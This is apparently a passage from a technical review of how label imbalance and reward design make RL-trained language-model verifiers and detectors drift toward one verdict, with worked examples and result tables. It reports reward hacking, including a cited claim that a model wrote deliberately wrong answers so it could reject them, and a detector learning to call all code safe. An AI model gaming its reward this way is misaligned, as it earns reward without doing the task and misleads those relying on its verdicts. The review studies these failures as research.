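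A collapsed model may still be able to tell cases apart internally. On the same logic task, where the model decides whether a statement can be derived from given facts and rules, ten models collapsed toward answering "derivable". Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On the collapsed models, the probe still ranked a derivable case above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. These models collapsed because the reward accepted "derivable" without proof, so the result may not carry over to verifiers that collapse because of their label mix. If it does, those verifiers would still hold information that rebalancing could bring back into their answers.

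### A model that supplies its own wrong answers

In these runs, the wrong solutions came from a source other than the verifier. Yang, Wang and colleagues, whose reward formula appeared earlier, instead trained Qwen2.5-7B only to judge, using new answers that the same model wrote during training. They reported severe reward hacking, meaning that the model found a way to earn reward without learning the task. They wrote that the model "seems" to write wrong answers deliberately, which is easy, and then labels all of them incorrect.

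Their formula shows why this would pay. A small drop in π, the share of correct answers, raises the expected reward at the rate

$$0.7\,(P_2 - P_1)$$

A verifier that is equally accurate on both labels earns no more reward when the answers get worse. But if the model's early answers are mostly wrong, as they were in the team's joint training, training pushes the verifier toward rejection, and P2, its recall on wrong answers, rises above P1, its recall on correct ones. Its expected reward then increases with the share of wrong answers. In the earlier example of a verifier that answers False whenever it is unsure, the expected reward would rise from 0.644 to 0.70 as the share of correct answers fell from 10% to zero. With no correct answers left, the model can earn the maximum reward by rejecting everything, and no examples remain that would push it back toward accepting.

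The word "deliberately" is questionable, because the training updated the model only on its critiques and discarded the answers, so no update directly reinforced writing a wrong answer. The answers could get worse only as a side effect, since the same weights produce both answers and verdicts. An update that makes rejection more likely might also make the model worse at solving problems, which would make the labels even more unequal and strengthen the next push toward rejection. This loop could happen without any strategy on the model's part. The paper reports lower test performance with fresh answers, but it doesn't report how the share of correct answers or the share of rejections changed during training, which would show whether the loop occurred.

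Training on a fixed set of answers prevents this loop. Yang, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question before training and built a balanced set from them. The model's later answers never enter this set, so rejecting everything earns 0.35 throughout training, however badly the model comes to solve problems. Training the model to judge the fixed set raised its average solving accuracy from 41.6% to 48.3%, so solving doesn't necessarily get worse when it isn't rewarded.

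But the fixed set was also balanced, and the paper doesn't state whether the fresh answers were. For joint training, the team used a filter that kept one correct and one wrong answer per question and dropped questions with only one kind. With that filter on, writing only wrong answers to a question would have earned nothing extra, so the team's explanation makes sense only if the filter was off in the failed run. If it was off, the failure could be due to the unequal labels, the fresh answers, or both.

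Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that fresh answers alone do not cause the problem. They also trained Qwen2.5 models only to judge their own new answers, on the same collection of mathematics problems. Every batch had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and they dropped questions that the model always got wrong. After 1,000 steps, the 7B model had not learned to write wrong answers, which would have put its score near zero. It solved 38.4% of benchmark problems on average, close to the 38.9% it reached when trained to solve problems.

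Balancing explains this result well, because it fixes π at one half and removes the gain from worse answers. But Chen and colleagues had no unbalanced run, so they can't show that their models would have failed without balancing. They also noted that answers are mostly wrong early in training and often mostly correct later. Without balancing, training might have pushed their verifier first toward rejecting answers and later toward accepting them.

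The empty answers that *$V_1$* guards against in joint training are a similar risk, but the paper presents them only as a possibility and shows no curve of this happening. The reverse collapse appears when the model's own verdict determines the reward for its answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a verifier that outputs Yes for almost every answer, because a more lenient verdict raises the reward without improving the answer.

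### How much weight the reports can bear

*RL Tango* and both Yang teams describe a drift toward rejection when wrong solutions were, or probably were, in the majority. Pan and colleagues saw recall on correct answers fall to near zero in a baseline without balanced sampling. The agreement between these groups is some evidence for the theory, since each result goes in the direction it predicts and separate teams are unlikely to have made the same coding mistake.

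Their runs were less independent than the number of teams suggests, though. The models that collapsed in *RL Tango*, in the two Yang papers and in Bottman and Oblomkov's code experiment were all Qwen2.5 models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Three of the four judged mathematics. Qwen2.5 models may share some tendency, such as finding fault with solutions too readily, that made rejection easier for them to learn than for other models.

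Single runs are also unreliable near the point where collapse begins. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two copies of a model on their logic task with the same payoffs but different random seeds. The copies looked alike for 30 steps, then one collapsed and the other recovered. None of the reports of verifiers that came to reject everything repeats the failed run with several seeds, so some of them may describe a setup that usually works. Few of them give the share of training examples with each label, and the 75% in *Critique to Verify* and the 100% in the buggy-program run are little evidence of what happens at 60%.

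Selective reporting makes it impossible to estimate how often verifiers collapse. These teams mentioned the failure because it justified a remedy. A team whose verifier trained well on data with 75% wrong solutions would have had little reason to write about the label mix, and a team that balanced its data from the start would never have learned whether its verifier would collapse without balancing.

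## Training reports: detectors for which one answer is easier to get right

Even on a balanced training set, a detector can find it harder to earn a reward with one verdict than with the other. A hallucination detector can return an empty list when it finds nothing wrong, but to report a hallucination it may have to identify the exact words. A vulnerability detector may have to name the type of flaw it reports. Several teams have blamed this difference for models drifting toward "no hallucination" or "safe". A small example shows when that explanation works.

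### Equal counts, unequal difficulty

Suppose a detector trains on 50 safe and 50 vulnerable pieces of code. It gets 90% of the safe ones right and 40% of the vulnerable ones. With one rollout per case, its verdicts are:

| | Answers "safe" | Answers "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 safe cases | 45 right | 5 wrong |
| 50 vulnerable cases | 30 wrong | 20 right |

If the reward depends only on the verdict, the difference in difficulty makes training correct the detector's lean toward "safe", even though "safe" earns a reward 45 times and "vulnerable" only 20 times. GRPO also discourages wrong verdicts, and 30 of the 35 wrong verdicts are "safe". The detector is right 60% of the time when it answers "safe" and 80% of the time when it answers "vulnerable". By the earlier formula for large groups, each safe case pushes toward "safe" with a strength of 0.30, and each vulnerable case pushes toward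 "vulnerable" with a strength of 0.49.

A stricter reward for "vulnerable" can reverse this. Suppose the detector must also name the type of flaw, and does so in a third of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts. "Vulnerable" now earns a reward only about 27% of the time, compared with 60% for "safe". The push from each vulnerable case falls to 0.24, below the 0.30 from each safe case, so the detector drifts toward "safe" even on a balanced set.

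The drift can also happen without a stricter reward if the errors always fall on the same cases. Suppose the detector catches the same 20 vulnerable cases and misses the other 30 in every rollout. All the rollouts in each of these 50 groups then give the same answer, so the groups produce no gradient. The safe cases still push the detector toward answering "safe" as long as its errors on them vary between rollouts.

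### Why an empty list pays better

*Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on RAGTruth, a benchmark of summaries, answers to questions and articles written from structured data. Human annotators marked every passage the source material didn't support. The models reason about a text and then list the passages they classify as hallucinated, or give an empty list if they find none.

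The reward is the span-F1 score, which compares the characters that the model marked as hallucinated with those that the annotators marked. Precision is the share of the model's marked characters that are hallucinated, recall is the share of hallucinated characters that it marked, and F1 is their harmonic mean. On a text without hallucinations, an empty list gets a reward of 1 and any other list gets 0. On a text with hallucinations, an empty list gets 0 and any other list gets its F1 score, which is usually well below 1.

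GRPO's normalization does not remove this difference. Suppose four of eight rollouts give an empty list. On a clean text, the empty lists get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. On a hallucinated text, the four non-empty lists might score 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, because two of them marked the wrong words. The empty lists then get −0.47 and the non-empty lists average +0.47, so the hallucinated text's push toward marking something is less than half as strong as the clean text's push toward marking nothing. The two lists that marked the wrong words get −0.47, the same as the empty lists.

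Before any training, Su and colleagues measured the advantages that Qwen2.5-7B's answers would receive. Empty lists got higher advantages on average than non-empty ones in all three kinds of text. During GRPO training, precision stayed fairly high and recall gradually fell.

The label counts are unlikely to explain this. The team gave hallucinated examples extra weight until both classes had equal amounts of data. The classes were probably equal only across all tasks combined, because the data-to-text task already had 3,048 hallucinated articles and 1,347 clean ones, and the extra weight would widen that gap. That mix should have encouraged the model to mark more hallucinations. Yet data-to-text was the only task in which the GRPO model had lower recall than a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, at 48.8% against 51.5%.

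### Halving the weight of clean texts

Su and colleagues scaled the advantages after normalization, because GRPO's normalization would cancel the effect of a smaller reward for a correct empty list. Their method, class-aware policy optimization (CAPO), multiplies every advantage on a clean text by 0.5, a value they chose using validation data. In the example with eight rollouts, the push from the clean text would fall from 1 to 0.5, close to the 0.47 from the hallucinated text.

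They also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so changing the reward does have an effect. The table gives the 7B models' results, averaged over the three tasks.

| Training method | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| CAPO | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, correct empty list earns 1.0 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
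| Dr. GRPO, correct empty list earns 0.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
| Dr. GRPO, correct empty list earns 0.1 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

The last three rows are good evidence that the reward causes the lean toward empty lists, since recall rises steadily as the reward for a correct empty list falls. CAPO's success is weaker evidence of this, because reducing the weight of clean texts should make a model mark more passages regardless of why it was marking too few.

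The middle setting for simple reward rescaling scored slightly higher than GRPO, at 54.7 against 54.2, although the team concluded that such rescaling performs worse. CAPO's average gain of 1.7 points comes mostly from data-to-text, where F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4 with standard deviations of 0.5 or less. F1 fell by 0.3 on summaries and rose by 1.4 on question answering, where both methods' standard deviations were larger than the gain.

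None of these models collapsed. The GRPO model still found nearly half of the hallucinated characters, compared with 12% before training. The team kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, so recall may have fallen further by the end of training than the table shows.

### A second test of CAPO

Dong and colleagues compared GRPO and CAPO on RAGTruth with a newer 4B model, starting both from the same supervised checkpoint. They drew their 10,000 training examples at random, and about 45% of RAGTruth's training texts contain hallucinations, so the labels were close to even. They also reported how well each model made the binary judgment of whether a text contained any hallucination. The recall on clean texts below is calculated from their precision figures and the approximate label counts in the test set.

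| Model | Recall on hallucinated texts | Recall on clean texts | Balanced accuracy | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 86.0% | about 91% | about 88% | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 80.5% | about 94% | about 87% | 60.2 |
| CAPO | 84.8% | about 91% | about 88% | 60.4 |
| SOPO | 81.9% | about 94% | about 88% | 63.3 |

GRPO made the model more likely to label a text clean. Recall fell by 5.5 points on hallucinated texts and rose by about 3 on clean ones. CAPO reversed most of both changes, with almost no change in balanced accuracy or span-F1. On this benchmark, CAPO seems to have made the model report hallucinations more readily than GRPO did, without making it much better at distinguishing hallucinated texts from clean ones.

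The lean toward one answer mattered more on other data. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking datasets, CAPO's balanced accuracy averaged 75.3% over ten test runs, compared with 72.6% for GRPO. On HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark, CAPO's accuracy was 69.2% and GRPO's was 67.5%.

Dong and colleagues nevertheless call CAPO's scaling "mathematically unsound". They argue that scaling GRPO's advantages after normalization stops them from averaging zero within each group, which biases the gradient. That would be true if the scaling factor varied within a group, for example with answer length. But CAPO's factor depends on the text's true label, which is the same for every rollout in the group, so the scaled advantages still average zero. Their experimental evidence comes from their own penalty, not from CAPO. Training became unstable when they applied that penalty after normalization,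 but it varied between rollouts.

CAPO does change how much each class contributes to the overall objective, but this is its purpose.

SOPO itself is designed to make the difficult answer easier to reach. When the model's answer scores below 0.6, a larger teacher model may point out the faulty step in its reasoning and ask a guiding question, without giving the answer. The model can then try again, up to six times in all. The reward is the average over its attempts, scaled down for each extra attempt, so the model can't gain by failing on purpose to get help. At test time, the model works without the teacher and answers once.

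Over ten test runs, SOPO's span-F1 averaged 63.3, against 59.8 for CAPO and 59.5 for GRPO. The 95% interval for its lead over CAPO is 1.5 to 5.8 points, but this excludes variation between training runs because the team trained each model only once. The gain came mainly from identifying the hallucinated words more accurately. SOPO's recall on hallucinated texts was 81.9%, closer to GRPO's than to CAPO's, so most of the bias toward answering "clean" remained.

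### When the detector must name the flaw

The clearest report of collapse on balanced data comes from work on detecting vulnerable code. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) paired every vulnerable C or C++ function in their training set with its patched version, so the two labels were equally common. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked analyses, then trained it with GRPO under two different rewards. One required only the right verdict, and the other required the right type of vulnerability.

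Both runs ended up performing worse than the fine-tuned model they started from. Under the stricter reward, the model learned to call every sample safe. For the reward based on the verdict alone, the paper describes misleading signals from lucky guesses but no such collapse. It gives no recall figures for either run, but the contrast fits the worked example, in which balanced labels protect the detector from collapse until a "vulnerable" verdict has to meet a higher standard.

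The likelihood-ratio rule from the theory section shows how much the standard matters. Let t be the chance that the detector names the right type when it correctly calls code vulnerable, and let π now be the share of vulnerable cases. If "safe" needs no explanation, answering "vulnerable" earns more on average only when

$$\frac{P(e \mid \text{vulnerable})}{P(e \mid \text{safe})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi\,t}$$

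Li and colleagues analyzed answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and found that 1,907 of its 5,527 correct "vulnerable" verdicts named the right type, so t was about 0.35. On a balanced set, the evidence for a vulnerability would have to be 2.9 times as likely in vulnerable code as in safe code before "vulnerable" became the better answer. The threshold would be the same for a detector rewarded only for its verdict if 74% of its training cases were safe. Requiring the type can therefore create the same incentive to answer "safe" as a badly unbalanced set, and the threshold would be higher for a smaller model that names the type less reliably.

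Part of the difference comes from the scoring rule, although the team inferred that safe verdicts are inherently easier. In their later experiments, another model judges each answer against the public description of the flaw and its patch. The detector is right on vulnerable code only if it identifies that flaw, and it is wrong on patched code if it claims that the same flaw is still there. A detector that named some unrelated flaw in every function, and so never answered "safe", would apparently fail almost every vulnerable case and pass almost every patched one, which would make the patched cases look easy.

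### What the difficulty weights added

VULPO, the team's own training method, gives credit for a correct verdict, and its judge adds more for locating the relevant code and explaining the cause. For patched code, the detector has to explain how the fix prevents the flaw, so a bare "safe" no longer earns the full reward. VULPO also multiplies the advantages on vulnerable code by a weight above 1, uses a separate weight to increase the advantages on cases that few rollouts get right, and omits the division by the standard deviation.

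Li and colleagues trained the model with and without the two weights. The table includes the share of pairs in which the model judged both the vulnerable and the patched version correctly.

| Version | Both right, one attempt | Both right, at least once in eight attempts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | 14.95% | 34.62% | 28.26 |
| No difficulty weights | 19.91% | 44.87% | 36.67 |
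| Weight on vulnerable code only | 20.58% | 47.21% | 38.52 |
| Weight on hard cases only | 20.13% | 46.19% | 37.33 |
| Both weights | 22.60% | 53.91% | 40.09 |

Most of the improvement over the fine-tuned model appeared without either weight. The weight on vulnerable code added only 0.67 points to the score for a single attempt. The test set has 985 pairs and the team reported no repeated training runs, so a difference that small could be chance. Both weights together added 2.69 points, which is more convincing but doesn't isolate the effect of the label weight.

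The version without weights didn't collapse either, so the table can't show that the label weight prevents collapse. The richer reward may already have prevented it. When the team removed the credit for location and explanation, training became unstable and gave the worst results. Weighting vulnerable code too heavily also lowered performance, possibly because the model settled on a few patterns that earned high rewards.

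The finished model still tended not to report the target flaw. The published pair scores imply that it identified the flaw in 28% of vulnerable functions, up from 17% after fine-tuning and 9% in the original Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy on patched functions fell from 95% after fine-tuning to 88%. In about two thirds of pairs, it found the target flaw in neither version.

### A detector that got worse on the hardest cases

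In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a similar drift with a less severe reward. They first trained a 7B model to detect vulnerabilities using the reasoning of two larger models, then tried to improve it with GRPO. The reward was highest when both the verdict and the type of flaw were right, lower when only the verdict was right, lower still when the answer was completely wrong, and lowest when the format was wrong.

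Performance fell, and the share of vulnerable code that the model missed rose "dramatically", though the paper gives no figures for this run. Nie and colleagues suspected reward hacking. The model gets no penalty when every rollout on a case fails, and calling code vulnerable earns the top score only if the model also names the right type of vulnerability. They think the model therefore learned to answer "benign" as the easy option, but they didn't test this by changing the reward. They left reinforcement learning with a better reward to future work and built their detector with supervised training alone.

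The partial credit complicates their explanation. On vulnerable code, naming the wrong type still earned more than answering "benign". The reward could favor "benign" only when the model was unsure whether the code was vulnerable, because a correct "benign" didn't require naming a type. If the partial credit was half the full reward and the model named the right type a third of the time, "vulnerable" would have the higher expected reward once the model was more than 60% sure. Without partial credit, the threshold would be 75%.

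The choice of training cases may have mattered more. The team used only cases that the two larger models had failed to answer correctly, because these were the most difficult. A small model taught by those two would probably fail in every rollout on many of them. If this happened more often with vulnerable code, the vulnerable cases would have had no effect on training while the benign ones kept pushing the model toward "benign", as in the example with errors that always fall on the same cases.

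The same selection may also have changed the ratio of benign to vulnerable samples. The full training set was almost even, with 6,585 benign and 6,382 vulnerable samples, but the paper doesn't give the split among the difficult ones. Mislabeled samples would also tend to end up in the difficult group. Nie and colleagues found that PrimeVul, one of their data sources, sometimes labels benign code as vulnerable, and a model can't find a real flaw in that code however carefully it looks.

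## Controlled comparisons: balancing the training examples

Most of the reports above describe one failed run and the recipe that replaced it. Training the same model once on the original set and once on a balanced set gives better evidence. Such comparisons are scarce, partly because many teams balance the labels as a precaution. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), for example, does so when training a model to judge scientific answers. In the comparisons that exist, balancing has usually changed more than the label mix, and the other changes depend on the balancing procedure.

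### Four ways to balance 1,000 examples

Suppose a solver has written ten solutions to each of 100 problems, and 800 of the 1,000 solutions are wrong. It failed every time on 50 problems and succeeded every time on 5. The remaining 45 problems have 150 correct and 300 wrong solutions in total.

| Procedure | True examples | False examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 200 | 800 | The label mix stays unequal |
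| Drop examples with the common label | 200 | 200 | 600 wrong solutions go unused |
| Repeat examples with the rare label | 200, four times each | 800 | One pass takes 1,600 cases, with few distinct correct solutions |
| Draw equal numbers for each batch | 20 per batch of 40 | 20 per batch of 40 | Either of the two costs above |
| Keep one correct and one wrong solution per problem | 45 | 45 | 910 solutions and 55 whole problems go unused |

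Dropping and repeating are old techniques, and neither is better in every case. According to *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026), dropping loses information about the common class, while repeating makes the rare class look "spikier" than it really is. A verifier that sees the same 200 correct solutions repeatedly may begin to recognize them. Reinforcement learning probably reduces this problem a little, because the model writes new reasoning each time, but it still reads the same 200 solutions. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) proves upper bounds on the error of both techniques. The main term is larger for dropping, since fewer examples remain, but the bound for repeating has an extra term that depends on the number of rare examples.

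Drawing equal numbers of True and False cases for each batch keeps every update balanced. A random batch of 40 from an already balanced pool would often contain 17 or 23 True cases instead of 20. After ten balanced batches, the 200 True cases run out, and the developer has to either stop, which amounts to dropping the remaining False cases, or reuse the True cases, which amounts to repeating them.

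The choice matters less when the model keeps writing new solutions. In the self-verification experiments of Chen and colleagues, the model answered 128 problems eight times each at every step, and the team kept 64 correct and 64 incorrect answers out of the 1,024. They would have discarded most of the answers anyway to save computation. This method lacks enough examples only when fewer than 64 of the answers, about 6%, are correct or fewer than 64 are incorrect.

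Keeping one correct and one wrong solution per problem discards by far the most examples, but unlike the other procedures, it prevents a verifier from guessing the label from the problem alone. Random dropping leaves 400 examples, half of them correct, but about 125 of the 200 wrong solutions come from problems that the solver always failed. A verifier that could recognize the three groups of problems would be right on about 81% of these examples without reading any solutions. On the 45 pairs, it would be right half the time. To prevent such guessing, Shi and Jin also dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all wrong, but they did not reduce the rest to pairs.

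### A judge of reasoning steps that approved too much

Xiong and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, training a model to judge single reasoning steps. Most steps in their data were labelled correct, so they dropped some of those until the two labels were equally common. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on the balanced data and the original data.

The judges were tested on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,500 solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A judge has to find that step in a flawed solution and approve every step of a correct one. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so the score is low when either accuracy is low.

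The team repeated the comparison with three rules for labelling steps. The "any success" rule labels a step correct if any continuation from it succeeds. The "progress" rule also depends on how much the step changed the chance of success. The "ratio" rule divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it, and labels the step correct if the result exceeds a threshold. The accuracies below are averages over the four problem sets in ProcessBench.

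| Labelling rule | Training set | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any success | Balanced | 55% | 53% | 53.8 |
| Any success | Original mix | 28% | 69% | 40.0 |
| Progress | Balanced | 64% | 60% | 61.9 |
| Progress | Original mix | 38% | 70% | 49.4 |
| Ratio | Balanced | 59% | 63% | 60.5 |
| Ratio | Original mix | 36% | 73% | 47.9 |
| Ratio, no written reasoning | Balanced | 40% | 62% | 47.9 |

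Without balancing, the score fell by 12 to 14 points under every rule, and each time the judge caught far fewer errors and approved more correct solutions. Three consistent comparisons are stronger evidence than one, although all three used the same model and source of problems. The original mix also contained more data than the balanced set, so the advantage of balancing can't come from having more examples.

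Part of the fall comes from ProcessBench's use of the harmonic mean, which, for a given average, is lower when the two accuracies are further apart. Under the ratio rule, their plain average dropped by only about 7 points, from 61% to 54%. But the judge also became worse at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, as the results on Omni-MATH, the hardest collection, show. Its accuracy there fell from 49.4% to 29.4% on flawed solutions and went from 50.2% to 49.6% on correct ones. The other two rules gave the same pattern. If the judge had only become more willing to approve solutions, its accuracy on correct ones should have risen. The lack of any gain fits the earlier calculation that an unequal mix weakens the reward for correct reasoning.

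The judge in the last row of the table was trained on balanced data but gave its verdict without written reasoning. Its score matches the unbalanced judge's by coincidence. Xiong and colleagues describe its failure as a general decline on both kinds of solution, but by their figures nearly all of the loss was on flawed solutions. The unbalanced judge, by contrast, improved on correct solutions.

The result does not prove that even a slight imbalance does great harm. The paper gives the share of correct steps under the ratio rule as 56.5%, but that figure describes data from the 1.5B model, and the comparison used the 7B model. The team also set the ratio threshold at 0.7 for the larger model instead of 0.8. A lower threshold labels more steps correct, so the real mix was probably more unequal, by an unknown amount. The table also does not show that a worse imbalance does more damage. The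 "any success" rule labelled 70.2% of steps correct in the 1.5B data, compared with 56.5% under the ratio rule, yet the scores of the 7B judges fell by similar amounts under the two rules.

Dropping examples still left this team with more than enough data. Their labelled data for the 1.5B model contained about 3.5 million steps, 70.2% of them correct. About 2 million would remain after balancing, and a run of 800 updates with 1,024 cases each uses only about 820,000.

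### Random sampling against matched pairs

Yang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B jointly to solve questions and judge solutions, and compared two ways of dealing with unequal labels against a baseline. In the baseline, the model judged solutions sampled at random. The first method kept the random sampling but gave larger rewards for right verdicts on the rarer label. The second gave the model one correct and one wrong solution per question to judge. The test set had equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so accuracy on it is balanced accuracy.

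| Solutions to judge | Accuracy of verdicts | Accuracy in solving problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.9% | 57.3% |
| Random, with reweighted rewards | 77.4% | 58.0% |
| One correct and one wrong per question | 78.6% | 59.3% |

The matched pairs gave the most accurate verdicts on all five benchmarks, beating random sampling by 2 to 6 points. They also improved the model's solving score, which was 56.7% after training on solving alone. Learning to judge matched pairs as well added 2.6 points, compared with 0.6 for learning to judge randomly sampled solutions.

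Random sampling did surprisingly little harm. The early mix was more unbalanced than the one that Yang, Guo and colleagues used when their verifier drifted toward rejection, yet this verifier finished well above the 50% that a constant verdict would score. It probably avoided collapsing into a constant verdict because the share of correct solutions rose from about 10% to about 45% during training. It also didn't start reinforcement learning from scratch, since it had already been trained on 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5.

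Reweighting recovered 2.5 of the 3.7 points that separate random sampling from matched pairs. Because reweighting kept the same sampling rule and changed only the rewards, 2.5 points is the better estimate of the effect of unequal labels. The other 1.2 points could have several causes, because the pair filter changes the questions as well as the labels. The team sampled five solutions to each question. If each solution had a 10% chance of being correct, only 41% of the questions would yield a pair, and since real questions differ in difficulty, the true share must be lower. Early in training, the filter therefore removed most of the questions, mainly the hardest. It also kept verdicts from greatly outnumbering solutions in each update.

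The test also favored the verifier trained on the filter's matched pairs. The team built the test the way the filter builds its training set, by taking questions that had both correct and wrong solutions and picking one of each. The table lacks per-class recalls, so it doesn't show whether the verifier trained on random solutions rejected too many of them, as the team's formula predicts.

### A collapse with several possible causes

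The most striking contrast is also the hardest to interpret. Pan and colleagues trained models without an answer key by treating a model's most common answer to each question as correct. As a baseline, they combined this voting with an existing method in which the model checks its answer and revises it if the check fails. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the baseline's recall on correct answers fell to near zero, and its recall on wrong answers rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy after revision then dropped from around 45% to almost nothing, and accuracy on the first attempt fell after that.

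The paper's own method, CoVerRL, trained stably on the same model. Its verifier judges up to eight solutions with the most common answer, then judges one solution with the rarest answer the same number of times. Half of the verdicts should therefore be "correct" and half "wrong". But CoVerRL also uses GRPO where the baseline used PPO, and it skips a question unless most of the verdicts accept the common answer. This rule is a safeguard, because if the verifier rejected everything, every question would be skipped and the verifier would have nothing to train on.

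Other experiments narrow the list of causes. On Qwen3-1.7B, the team removed the rule for skipping questions in one run and replaced the eight solutions with a single one in another. Performance dropped a little each time but didn't collapse. PPO can't be the whole explanation either, because Shi and Jin used it to train a very accurate verifier on filtered data. The team didn't try the obvious test of running the baseline with equal numbers of each label and changing nothing else.

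The label counts alone may not have caused the collapse. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 42.7% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark before training, and the training problems came from the same collection. If they were about as hard, at least about 43% of the solutions counted as correct at the start, because the most common answer to a problem is always at least as common as the correct one. By the earlier formula, a mix with 43% correct solutions pushes toward rejection only about a sixth as hard as one with 10%.

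Pan and colleagues offer a different explanation. Solutions that reach the common answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong solutions fail in many ways, so the training examples vary much more under one label and the model overfits to it. This may well be right, but the run with a single solution per common answer counts against it. That run removed most of the variety among the positive examples, and the verifier still didn't collapse as long as the counts were equal.

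### When balancing made no difference

The main opposing result comes from Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*. They trained a 70B reward model (a model that scores other models' responses) to judge, Yes or No, whether a response satisfies a principle such as clarity or accuracy. Before a final filter for agreement between annotators, 64.6% of the labels were Yes. To test whether this imbalance mattered, the team dropped examples until each principle had as many Yes labels as No labels.

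With balanced training examples, the model's score on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, fell from 83.6 to 81.5, and its score on JudgeBench, a similar test, stayed at 76.3. Wang and colleagues concluded that the slight imbalance in the original examples had no substantial effect.

The balanced set had about 16,000 examples, less than half of the 33,000 in the unbalanced set. Balancing removed every example of a principle if they were all Yes or all No, so the model also trained on fewer kinds of principle. Another of the team's experiments suggests that the loss of data could account for the lower score. When they made the agreement filter stricter and kept only 11,000 examples, without balancing, the RM-Bench score fell to 81.9, almost as low as with balancing. Balancing may have lowered the score only because it removed so much data, and may otherwise have been harmless or even slightly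 useful.

The benchmarks also couldn't have detected a lean toward Yes, because both test only which of two responses the reward model scores higher. A score is the log-probability of Yes minus the log-probability of No. Suppose a model trained on balanced labels gives two responses scores of 0.4 and −0.2. In the ideal case, training on 64.6% Yes labels would add 0.6 to each, making them 1.0 and 0.4. The model's answer for the weaker response would change from No to Yes, but the stronger response would still score higher. Wang and colleagues also argue that a label bias mostly shifts all the scores together.

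This model also wasn't trained with reinforcement learning. It learned from the labels directly, which in theory limits its lean to the base rate. Xiong and colleagues found supervised training more robust to flaws in the data. *RLBFF* also reports a second judge, Qwen3-32B, trained with GRPO on the unbalanced labels. It ranked responses even better, scoring 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench. Its reward depended on the probabilities of Yes and No, so rollouts with the same verdict could earn different rewards. This run shows that reinforcement learning on a moderately unequal mix can produce a good ranker. However, there was no matching run on balanced labels, and ranking scores don't measure how often the judge answered Yes.

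### When the label mix changes the verdict

The likelihood-ratio rule helps to explain why these results differ. With 65% Yes labels, the prior odds in favor of Yes are about 1.9 to 1, so balancing changes the best verdict only when the evidence favors No by less than 1.9 to 1. That limit rises to 5.7 to 1 when 85% of the examples share one label, and to 9 to 1 when 90% do. A moderate imbalance therefore matters mostly for cases that are hard to judge, while a severe one matters for nearly all cases except those with decisive evidence. The ranking of cases stays the same if every score moves by the same amount.

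The strength of the evidence also depends on how thoroughly the model checks each example. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to judge competition programs, and the model could use tools to check each program before answering. The correct verdict was "unaccepted" for 85% of the programs in the training set. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the training reward rose, but accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58% and the model used its tools less and less. These results are consistent with the model learning the base rate. Running a program may give decisive evidence of a subtle bug when reading it gives only weak evidence, so an unequal mix of training examples can be harmful even in a task where good evidence is available.

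Moderate imbalance can also bias supervised verifiers that are trained to accept or reject. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026), about 63% of the training examples for a verifier of generated images were positive, close to the share in *RLBFF*. With an ordinary loss, the verifier leaned toward accepting images and was worse at rejecting bad ones. A loss that gives more weight to misclassified examples improved the overall result by 3.7%. That loss emphasizes hard examples whatever their label, so some of the improvement may not come from correcting the imbalance.

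Equal numbers aren't always the best target. *Omni-Persona* (2026) varied the mix in small steps while training Qwen2.5-Omni-3B by reinforcement learning to answer questions or abstain when the material didn't contain the answer. Trained only on answerable questions, the model recalled the answer to 43.0% of them and abstained correctly on 0.6% of unanswerable ones. With equal numbers, it abstained correctly 63.0% of the time, but recall on answerable questions fell to 24.3%, almost 10 points below the untrained model. A ratio of 1 answerable question to 0.6 unanswerable ones brought recall back to nearly its original level and kept much of the ability to abstain.

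As with the detectors that had to name a flaw, one response is easier to get right than the other, because a model can abstain without knowing the answer. Suppose a correct response of either kind earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a model that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones answers 43% of the answerable ones correctly. On an equal mix, always answering earns an average of 0.215 and always abstaining earns 0.50, so training would push this model toward abstaining. The two strategies earn the same only when there are about 43 unanswerable questions for every 100 answerable ones.

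## Controlled comparisons: reweighting rewards and gradients

Balancing a training set usually means discarding examples, whereas reweighting keeps them all and gives more weight to those with the rarer label. A developer can apply the weight to the reward or to the advantage that GRPO computes from it, but GRPO can completely cancel a weight applied to the reward.

### Rewards that pay as if the labels were balanced

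Yang, Wang and colleagues derived weights that make an unbalanced set pay like a balanced one. Let π again be the share of correct solutions. Accepting a correct solution earns 0.35/π, rejecting a wrong one earns 0.35/(1 − π), and a wrong verdict earns nothing. With recalls P1 and P2 on correct and wrong solutions, the expected reward is

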